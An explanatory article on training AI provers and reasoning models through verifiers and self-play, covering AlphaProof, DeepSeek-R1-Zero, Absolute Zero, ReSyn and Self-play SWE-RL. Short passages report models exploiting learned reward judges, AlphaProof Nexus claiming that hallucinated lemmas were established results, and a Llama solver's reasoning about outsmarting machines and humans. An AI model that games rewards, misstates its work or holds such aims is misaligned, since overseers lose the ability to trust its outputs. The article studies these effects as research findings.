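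Self-play also provides an opponent of matching strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so the results contain almost no information. An opponent that improves at the same rate keeps the odds near even, so each result provides close to one bit. Still, the results of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million training games amount to at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. The search provides far more detailed targets, with a probability for every possible move in every position, although those targets partly depend on the network's own estimates.

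Finally, even random play produces a training signal. Two random Go players will eventually fill much of the board or reach the 722-move limit, and a simple scoring rule then determines the winner. Random chess games often end in a draw, but some end in checkmate. The first network can therefore learn something from its first games, such as that losing many pieces is bad, and its search becomes slightly better than random.

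### Proof as a game against no one

Lean represents a theorem as a type and a proof as a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the whole-number type in an ordinary programming language. A small program called the kernel checks whether the term has that type.

People usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. In a proof that $n(n+1)$ is even for every natural number $n$, for example, the induction tactic replaces the original goal with two others, the case $n = 0$ and the step from $n$ to $n + 1$. Further tactics close these goals, and the proof is complete when none remain. Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it, so that people can leave gaps while they work.

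According to *AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into Lean, Lean can certify that its kernel accepts a translated proof and that the proof contains no placeholders. The paper's other two requirements need a judge. Lean checks only the formal version of a theorem, so it can't verify that this version states what the author of the English theorem meant.

Searching for a proof resembles playing a game in which the open goals are the position, tactics are the moves and a position with no goals left is a win. Lean is a perfect simulator for this game because it computes the exact effect of each tactic. But there is no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. A prover that started with random play, as AlphaZero did, would also fail almost every time, because tactics are text and most random text isn't valid Lean. Even random choices among valid tactics would rarely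 complete a hard proof.

### How AlphaProof learned

DeepMind announced AlphaProof in 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues dealt with the missing early signal by first training a network to imitate human work. They pretrained the 3-billion-parameter network on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Each example pairs a proof state with the tactic that a person used there.

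Training AlphaProof by reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had written in Lean. The researchers collected about 1 million problems in ordinary language, and a language model translated them into about 80 million formal statements. The researchers gave the prover no human proofs of these statements. Instead, it searched for proofs using a network that proposed tactics and Lean, which executed them, and the researchers then used what the search found for training.

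AlphaProof uses a program called the matchmaker, instead of a matched opponent, to choose the next problem and how much search to allow. The matchmaker gives a weight of 1 to statements it classes as interesting, 0.1 to undecided ones, 0.001 to those the prover has fully mastered and 0 to those the prover has disproved. A new problem gets 250 search simulations, and each failure raises the allowance by 17%, up to 16,000, so a problem reaches the limit after about 27 failures.

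The human examples still made up 10% of the training mix throughout the main reinforcement learning run, which lasted a million steps with 4,096 examples in each. If every batch contained that share, training repeated each human example about 1,400 times. Most of the mix came from AlphaProof's own search, which supplied a store of up to 60 million pairs of states and tactics, 200 times the size of the human set.

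### Why a mistranslated problem is still useful

A model that translates 1 million problems into 80 million statements will make many mistakes. For example, it might translate "subtracting a number and then adding it back changes nothing" as $a - b + b = a$ for all natural numbers. In Lean this is false, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. If $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, then $a - b$ is 0 and the left side is 5, not 2.

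AlphaProof can still learn from this statement by disproving it. During the main training run, half of its attempts aimed at a disproof, and Lean checks a disproof as strictly as a proof. Another bad translation might turn a hard problem into a trivial one. The proof would still be valid, but the matchmaker would soon stop choosing such an easy problem. A statement that nobody can prove or disprove wastes computing time but adds no false proof to the data.

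The translator's mistakes therefore affect which questions the prover practises on, but they cannot make a wrong answer count as right. By the false-belief test, the proofs are verifier-grounded, while the claim that a formal statement matches its English original is generator-grounded. Mistranslations are acceptable in training, but a proof of the wrong statement would earn no points in a competition, so people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand.

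### Extra training at test time

For its hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains after it has seen the question. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases, simpler versions and generalisations, and the prover then trains by reinforcement learning on the variants and the original. Easier variants give it successes to learn from when all its attempts at the original fail. A mix of Mathlib examples and some of the prover's earlier output still makes up 25% of the training data at this stage.

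Hubert and colleagues report how often AlphaProof solved past olympiad problems with different amounts of computation:

| Method | Computation per problem | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% |

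In algebra, 360 times more computation for search raised the success rate by about 8 points. Switching to test-time training, with another hundredfold increase in computation, added about 15 points. In number theory, the extra search helped more than the switch did. The table has no result for search alone at 50 TPU-days, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from training and how much from the additional computation. On university-level problems from the Putnam competition, test-time training raised the success rate in every subject except geometry, where the rate fell from 39.5% to 35.0%.

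At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

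Other systems have since gone further with the same checker. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

### Is AlphaProof more like AlphaGo or AlphaZero?

Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, has cited both AlphaProof and AlphaZero as examples of systems that learn for themselves overtaking systems trained on human examples. Critics replied that AlphaProof is better compared to AlphaGo because both began by imitating people and then improved through reinforcement learning.

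The critics are right about AlphaProof's origins, and the 10% of human examples in its main training run strengthens their case. Humans also influence it through the questions, most of which are translations of problems that people wrote, and through Mathlib, whose theorems the prover can use as single steps. One published proof of an olympiad inequality uses only two tactics. The first applies Mathlib's theorem on weighted geometric and arithmetic means, and the second finishes the algebra automatically.

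Hoogland's comparison fits the training method better. During reinforcement learning, an attempt succeeded if Lean accepted the proof, and no reward depended on resembling a human proof. Some of the resulting proofs are very unlike anything a mathematician would write. For example, AlphaProof's proof for a 2016 Putnam competition problem about an integral includes a case for the possibility that there are no real numbers. The case is pointless but easy to prove, and Lean accepts it because a valid proof can contain useless steps.

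AlphaGo Zero showed that human games were unnecessary for learning Go. The equivalent experiment for AlphaProof would start from random weights, and would be much harder because the prover would have no early signal to learn from. AlphaProof therefore shows that a verifier can take a prover well beyond its human examples, but leaves open whether a prover could learn without them.

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, avoided human proofs in a different way. Its training problems began as random geometric diagrams. A deduction program applied known rules of geometry to each diagram until it found nothing new, then traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs. Some of the proofs used points that the theorem didn't mention. To show that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, one can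 add the midpoint of the third side and compare the two halves.

Such extra points are hard to find by deduction alone, so DeepMind trained a language model from scratch to propose them. When the deduction program got stuck on a new problem, the model suggested a point and the program resumed. The combination solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method.

AlphaGeometry's model learned to imitate proofs generated by a program, using the ordinary imitation loss and no human examples or reinforcement learning. People supplied the deduction rules and the language for describing diagrams. The rules guarantee every step, so the data is verifier-grounded even though there was no separate stage of checking and rejection. AlphaProof, by contrast, used both human examples and a reward.

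### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and a program that solves them may still depend on familiar techniques. An unsolved problem is a stronger test. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, which was built to attempt such problems. It relies mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, which edits a Lean file, receives error messages from the compiler and tries again.

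In the full version, several copies of the model work from a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Lean doesn't measure partial progress, so a cheaper language model ranks the unfinished proofs by how promising they look. The copies can also call AlphaProof to prove or disprove a particular step. The rankings are generator-grounded, but they affect only where the search goes next, and a finished proof still has to pass Lean.

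Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on 353 open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved 9, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number patterns. Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, excluding the computation used on the 344 failures.

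Problem 125 illustrates the difficulty. Let $A$ be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and $B$ the same for base 4. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set fill a positive share of the whole numbers. Up to a large $N$, $A$ has roughly $N^{0.63}$ members and $B$ roughly $N^{0.5}$. This gives about $N^{1.13}$ pairs, more than enough to cover every number up to $N$, so counting alone cannot answer the question. The system proved that the lower density, a standard measure of this share, is zero. Its proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4.

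Matching the formal statements to the intended problems needed more care here than in AlphaProof's training. Problem 125 originally said only "density", and the system first solved a version with a different definition from the one the researchers settled on. They corrected the statement, and the system solved the corrected version. In another case, it proved a result about real-valued functions, and the mathematician Ben Green then explained that his question was about complex-valued ones. A language model had translated the OEIS conjectures into formal statements. For these, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms, and people then reviewed the statements.

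To see which parts of the system mattered, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested simpler versions on the nine solved Erdős problems. The basic version, which used Gemini and the Lean compiler without AlphaProof or the shared collection, solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the basic version on two of the harder problems, but roughly half as cost-efficient on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone, using tree search, nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

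This comparison covers only problems that the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the simpler versions would have solved any of the other 344. It also leaves out AlphaProof's test-time training, its strongest method. Even so, the better prover was a large general model trained on a large amount of human text, which supports the critics' view that human knowledge matters in this field. Nexus doesn't retrain Gemini on the proofs it finds, so the results are evidence about search with a verifier, not about the effect of training on those proofs.

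Later work has used similar tests. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave a simpler agent Lean and some mathematical software and let it try to prove or disprove each conjecture, usually with a $50 limit. *h1* (2026) compared another prover with Nexus on six of the Erdős problems. That prover solved five, but every attempt at problem 125 ran out of time in Lean, so Lean could not confirm a proof.

Language models have also produced research results without a proof checker. The Decoder, a technology news site, argues that results such as an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points are in some ways more impressive, because the model had to make the whole argument in ordinary language. But without a checker, experts have to find any mistakes. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined Nexus's most promising failures, they found that the model had often moved the whole difficulty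 into one unproved lemma. On several problems it claimed that such lemmas were established results in the literature, but the researchers found that it had hallucinated them. A reader of an ordinary written proof might have trusted the reference, but in Lean each of these lemmas remained an open goal.

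## Unit tests, code executors and tasks that models set themselves

Almost no software and very little mathematics comes with a Lean proof. To train language models on the rest, developers use simpler checks. For a question with a short answer, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For code, the program runs unit tests, which call a function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These checks guarantee less than a proof checker does, but they cover far more of what people use language models for, and developers can run them millions of times.

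### Keeping the attempts that worked

The simplest way to learn from such a check is rejection sampling. Zhao and colleagues describe STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) as one of the first methods to improve a language model's reasoning this way. The questions and their correct answers stay fixed. The model writes its own reasoning for each question, a program discards any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest and tries again. When the model fails a question, STaR also gives it the correct answer as a hint and keeps any reasoning that then reaches it, so that harder questions stay in the training set.

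A model can also reach the right answer by luck, and how often depends on the form of the question. Suppose a model reasons correctly on half of its questions and guesses on the other half. If each question has five options, one in six accepted solutions is a guess with made-up working. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), only about one accepted solution in a thousand is a guess.

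Rejection sampling discards failed attempts and treats a success on an easy question the same as a success on a hard one. The reinforcement learning methods that replaced it in most reasoning models correct both faults by comparing attempts.

### Eight attempts at one question

The best-known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how it works. For each question the model makes a group of $G$ attempts, and a program gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

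$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24, and two of them end in 408. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. With other numbers of successes, the advantages are:

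| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | – | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect on the model. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the question has no effect. A fixed set of questions becomes less useful as the model improves, because it answers more of them correctly on all eight attempts. This is one reason researchers wanted models to set their own tasks.

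The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if one of the two correct attempts contained a false step that a later step happened to cancel, training would make the false step more likely too.

The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward from an unfinished answer, and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. The second network is usually about as large as the first, and predicting the reward is hard when answers are long, because the model may later correct what it has written so far. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. Both methods also limit how far the model can move in one update. GRPO removes the incentive to change an attempt's probability further once it has moved by more than a set ratio, and usually includes the KL penalty that keeps the model near a reference model.

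### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models with open weights. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was the first prominent open example of a large model that learned to reason by RLVR without fine-tuning on worked solutions. It was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model. Guo and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

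A short template required the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason. A program awarded two equally weighted rewards, one for following the format and one for a correct result. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the stored one, and for programming problems, it ran the code on prepared test cases. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

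Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty was weak, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the current one. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift but did not keep its writing close to the base model's.

During training, R1-Zero's average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average for human contestants. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length, and the model increasingly went back over its steps and tried alternatives. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages.

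The check applied only to answers, which also let the model's text become less like human writing. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one line of reasoning, and readers found it hard to follow. To correct this in the second model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance.

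R1-Zero did not learn to reason from nothing, since people had supplied much of what it practised on and its base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains that this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and with it many examples of written-out reasoning. According to the supplement, this training enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick the good ones. The base model's success rate on AIME questions was 15.6%, so most groups of 16 attempts at a question of average difficulty would contain at least one correct answer to reward.

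R1's training mixes the two kinds of data. It began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The model then generated many solutions, and developers kept the best by rejection sampling. They added material on writing and other subjects, partly from data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. A program could not check the writing examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, puts the combined set at about 800,000 examples.

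A final stage of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness, as scored by a network trained on 66,000 comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. Guo and colleagues used this reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit it when trained on it for longer. According to Nature Asia, R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics test, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. The extra stages therefore improved its mathematics only slightly, and their main purpose was to produce a model whose answers people could read and use.

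### What followed R1-Zero

Researchers soon repeated the experiment on small models. Zhao and colleagues list several that were built by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 8,500 to 57,000 mathematics questions. In the best of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, the training raised the average of the mathematics and programming scores from 39.8 to 48.6.

Software engineering was harder to automate because a realistic task involves a whole repository, the collection of files that make up a project. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, describe an earlier system, SWE-RL, as the first open use of reinforcement learning for such tasks. Yang and colleagues point out that its reward measured how closely the model's change to the code resembled the recorded change. A program computed this reward automatically, but the model was still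 learning, by trial and error, to produce something that resembled a stored text. Later systems such as DeepSWE instead run the project's tests and reward any change that passes.

Checking code with tests requires tasks that come with tests. SWE-Gym has 2,400 tasks drawn from real problems in 11 projects. SWE-rebench collected more than 21,000 through an automated search of GitHub. SWE-smith reached 50,000 by using programs and models to insert bugs into 128 existing repositories. All three sets stay fixed as the model being trained improves.

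### R1's solutions as a textbook for smaller models

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* also announced six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. DeepSeek made them by ordinary fine-tuning of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's output.

Suppose R1 solves 17 × 24 by splitting 24 into 20 and 4, and a program confirms the answer. The solution is verifier-grounded, and it remains so when a smaller student model is trained on it, because the answer has still been checked. But the student's loss measures only how well it predicts R1's tokens. A student that would have computed 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracted 17 would also be correct and would earn the full reward in reinforcement learning, but this loss pushes it towards R1's method.

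The student therefore learns by imitating R1's distribution of verified solutions, including their false starts, repeated checks and use of the word "wait". R1 developed some of these habits through training on rewards, but the student copies them as a writing style, along with whatever R1 had kept from human text.

A developer who deliberately leaves out synthetic data can still take in a good deal of it from the web. According to the supplement, DeepSeek pretrained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have started with habits from those models.

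### Absolute Zero: exercises from program, input and output

R1-Zero wrote its own solutions to questions it was given. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, also writes the questions, using a single language model that alternates between proposer and solver.

All its tasks come from triples of a program $p$, an input $i$ and an output $o$, where $o = p(i)$. Take a short program that adds up the digits of a number. With the input 408, its output is 12. Hiding one part of the triple gives three kinds of exercise:

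- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. Here the answer is 12.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. The proposer had 408 in mind, but 93 also gives 12 and therefore also passes.
- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 408 → 12 and 17 → 8, with a short description, and writes a program. The program must also work on pairs that the solver has not seen, such as 24 → 6. This prevents it from simply listing the known answers.

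The system uses Python both to produce the correct answers and to check the solver's work. The proposer writes only a Python program and its input, and the system runs them to obtain the output. The task is invalid if the program fails, returns nothing or uses a forbidden package. The system also runs each program twice and rejects it if the results differ, though this will miss a program whose output changes only occasionally. To check the solver's work, the system compares values or runs the solver's own input or program.

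This arrangement avoids the risk that a program and its model-written tests contain the same mistake. In Absolute Zero, the solver has to work out what a given program does, so running the program gives the correct answer even if the program has a bug. For example, a faulty leap-year function that returns true for every year divisible by four still makes a valid exercise. The correct answer for 1900 is true because that is what the function returns, even though 1900 was not a leap year.

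The descriptions in induction tasks are an exception, because nothing checks them. Suppose the proposer describes the faulty function as a test for leap years, and 1900 is among the hidden inputs. If the solver writes the correct leap-year rule, its function returns false for 1900 and fails. Python graded the answer correctly against the input-output pairs, but the generator-grounded description misled the solver.

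### Rewarding tasks that are hard but possible

A proposer that earned a reward for every valid task could write trivial ones forever, and one that earned it for defeating the solver could write impossible ones. Absolute Zero avoids both by letting the solver make several attempts at each new task. If $\bar r$ is the fraction that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

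If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the success rate is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. One correct attempt earns 0.875, the highest possible reward with eight attempts, but none at all earns nothing. Aiming for the hardest possible task is therefore risky. If the solver's true chance of success is $q$, the expected reward from eight attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = 1 - q - (1 - q)^8$$

The last term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the proposer gets a reward of 0 instead of 1. The expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when $q$ is about 0.26. It falls to about 0.50 for a task that the solver gets right half the time, and to about 0.29 for one that it gets right 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey gives a different formula from the original paper's, $\bar r(1 - \bar r)$, which would favour tasks that the solver gets right half the time.

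The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, -0.5 for a wrong one and -1 for a badly formatted one. Training uses the rewards from both roles to update the same weights. The update method resembles GRPO, but it compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task instead of with the rewards for other attempts at the same question.

New tasks go into a collection, and the proposer's prompt includes a few earlier ones with an instruction to write something different. The collection started with a single triple, whose program returns its input unchanged, and the base model generated the first batch of tasks from it. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without this example.

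### What the exercises taught

The tests were three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics problems, none of which had appeared in training. The table shows average scores before and after training. The overall score is the average of the programming and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Mathematics | Programming | Overall | Overall gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 → 38.4 | 52.0 → 55.2 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
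| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 18.8 → 26.5 | 51.2 → 54.9 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 23.9 → 39.1 | 56.6 → 61.6 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 20.2 → 43.0 | 60.0 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 → 6.8 | 28.5 → 31.6 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, even though every exercise was about code. Models trained by reinforcement learning on human-written programming problems gained only 0.65 points on average. Zhao and colleagues observed habits that could carry over to mathematics. In abduction tasks, for example, the solver tried one input after another until the output matched, and in deduction tasks it wrote down intermediate values as it went through the code.

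The 7-billion-parameter coder model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written questions. That lead depends on averaging two subjects. In mathematics alone it scored 39.1, and several models trained on human-written mathematics scored higher, up to 45.8. With Llama as the starting model, training on human-written questions also gave a higher overall score, 20.5 against 19.2. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so the coder model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% on one of them means four more correct answers.

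Task variety mattered more than the proposer's reward. In trials with the plain 7-billion-parameter model, training on deduction tasks alone reduced the final score from 46.8 to 43.3, and hiding earlier examples from the proposer reduced it to 43.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without rewarding it for choosing good tasks, the score fell to 45.4. The proposer still improved because both roles share the same weights.

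### How far "zero data" is true

Zhao and colleagues subtitled their paper "Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data", and the first version's abstract described learning "without relying on any external data". The later NeurIPS abstract uses a narrower phrase, "any external human or distillation data". This is accurate for the reinforcement learning stage, where nobody supplied questions, answers or worked solutions apart from the one trivial program.

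It would be wrong as a description of the whole system. The proposer can write a valid Python program on its first attempt because Qwen2.5 had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. A network with random weights would produce strings that Python rejects, so neither role would earn a reward. Researchers also wrote the prompts that explain the three kinds of task.

The results suggest that this inheritance affects how much a model can learn from the method. The coder variant, which had more code in its training, started 3.6 points behind the plain model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Its lower start left more room for improvement, but cannot explain why it finished higher. Larger coder models also gained more than smaller ones, and Llama, the weakest starting model, gained least. AlphaGo Zero learned without such an inheritance, starting from random play.

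Inherited text can also appear in output that the check does not cover. In one run with Llama, the solver's reasoning described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Python checked only the answers, so the reward did not specifically discourage such remarks in the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system that sets its own tasks still needs human oversight.

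Wei and colleagues object to "zero" self-play for a different reason. They argue that a person who learned only from a Python interpreter could eventually master every detail of the language, but would learn none of the knowledge that programmers have put into real projects, because it does not follow from Python's rules. For instance, an interpreter can show what a tax program outputs, but not what the tax law is. On this view, a model that sets its own tasks needs richer material than its own memory and a set of rules, and later systems have tried to provide it.

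### ReSyn: a model writes the marking program

*ReSyn* (2026) expands the range of tasks by having a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, write whole families of puzzles. Given a keyword, the model writes a program with three parts: one creates random puzzles at a chosen difficulty, one puts each puzzle into words, and one marks answers.

One of these families asks for the cheapest path through a grid of numbers, from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

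| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Always moving to the smaller neighbour gives a total of 25, but going down the left side and along the bottom gives 24. The marking program finds the minimum by calculating the smallest total for reaching each square in turn. It can do this for grids that Claude could not reliably solve in words, so a student trained on these puzzles could do better than the model that wrote them.

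The researchers started with about 100 keywords and asked for eight programs for each. Claude reviewed the programs, looking for ones that verify an answer by its properties instead of comparing it with one written in advance, and for puzzles that are much easier to solve by computer than by hand. It also checked the wording for gaps and loopholes. The researchers then removed any family in which Claude's success rate did not fall as the stated difficulty rose, which excluded puzzles that Claude always or never solved. This left 418 families, from which they generated 16,000 training puzzles.

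Reinforcement learning on these puzzles raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 65.9 to 75.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 11.2 to 14.3 on a harder version. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 9.8 to 14.0. Some of the keywords came from a model that had been shown examples from BIG-Bench Hard, so the puzzles probably resemble that test more than an arbitrary collection would. The AIME result is therefore better evidence that training on the puzzles improved performance on other kinds of problems.

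One comparison in the paper separates the effect of the marking programs from that of the puzzles. Training on answers worked out in words raised the BIG-Bench Hard score by 4% of its starting value, while training with marking programs raised it by 14%. Claude wrote both the answers and the programs, so the advantage came from letting a computer do the calculation.

Claude still supplies the rules that the marking programs apply. If it wrote a question that allowed diagonal moves and a program that did not, Python would run the program as written and reject correct answers to every puzzle in the family. ReSyn's data is therefore verifier-grounded in its arithmetic, but the match between question and program depends on a language model's judgement, much as AlphaProof's formal statements did. AlphaProof could tolerate such mismatches in training, but in ReSyn the student sees only the question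 in words, so a mismatch can reward a wrong answer to that question.

### Planting and repairing bugs

Wei and colleagues chose real software as their material. In their system, Self-play SWE-RL, one model with 32 billion parameters alternates between damaging a repository and repairing it. A round goes as follows:

1. The model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and writes a script that runs them and a parser that turns the output into a list of passes and failures.
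2. It breaks the code. Usually it removes a function or a file, or undoes an improvement that programmers made in the past.
3. It weakens or deletes some of the tests that would reveal the damage.
4. A program checks that the bug is real and the tests work.
5. In its other role, the same model receives the damaged project. Its only description of the problem is the set of test changes needed to restore the original tests.
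6. The program puts back the original test files and runs them. The repair earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

The checks in step 4 limit which of the model's bugs count as valid. The chosen tests must pass on the original project, and a minimum number must fail on the damaged version. A parser that always reported a pass would therefore produce no valid bug. Each damaged file must also contribute to a test failure, which the program checks by restoring one file at a time and looking for a test that passes again.

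The reward for planting a bug is adapted from Absolute Zero, with penalties added. An invalid bug earns −1, and a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs earns −0.8. Any other bug earns $1 - 1.8s$, where $s$ is the fraction of attempts in which the solver repairs it, so a bug repaired in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.55. The system can also turn the code left by a failed repair into a new bug, which resembles the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something.

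After training, the model scored 10.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points higher on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outscored a version of the same model that practised on issues whose descriptions and tests humans had written or selected. Both benchmarks describe their issues in ordinary language, which the self-play training never did, so the improvement did not come just from practice with the format. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which also developed the starting model.

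In other versions, a model that only planted bugs got worse at repairing them, and one that only repaired a stored collection of bugs improved less than one that did both. Without detailed guidance, the model planted trivial bugs, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and learned less from them. The best version used both removals and past changes from the project's history, so its bugs were instructive partly because they drew on a record of how people had developed the software.

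The repair rate, by contrast, made almost no difference to the bug planter's training. A simple reward for valid bugs worked nearly as well, perhaps because a few attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. Absolute Zero also showed only a small loss when its proposer received no rewards. Together, these results suggest that both systems gained more from a large supply of varied, valid tasks than from fine control over their difficulty.

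The system has no access to issue descriptions, instructions for running tests or the name of the programming language, but it still depends on tests written by people. Every test file it uses must already exist in the repository, and the model determines only which files to run and how to read the results. A repair can pass without resembling the programmers' code, so the reward does not require imitation, but what they built and tested still defines correct behaviour.

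### Who supplies the check

The systems can be compared by where their tasks come from and who wrote the means of marking them:

| System | Source of the tasks | Source of the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Existing question sets | Stored answers |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Existing question sets | Stored answers and prepared test cases, with matching rules from DeepSeek |
| Absolute Zero | The model in training | Python, with comparison rules from the researchers |
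| *ReSyn* | Programs written by Claude | Programs written by Claude |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The model in training, using real projects | Tests from the projects, with a script and parser from the model in training |

Yang and colleagues grade such systems by how much people still have to provide while the model learns. Their scale has five levels:

- **L0:** each training example comes with an answer, test or judgement from a person.
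- **L1:** people's criteria go into a reusable judge, such as a reward model.
- **L2:** rewards come mainly from sources other than human judgement, such as the model's confidence or the outcome of a game, but people still supply the tasks.
- **L3:** the system also generates or discovers its tasks or surroundings.
- **L4:** tasks, rewards and model all develop together, while people set the goals and limits. Yang and colleagues treat this level as an ideal.

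The survey discusses R1's rule-based rewards under L0, the lowest level on its scale, because every new question needs its own answer or tests, even though a program does the marking. R1-Zero could move far from human ways of reasoning while still depending on outside answers for every question, so the scale does not measure how closely a model imitates people.

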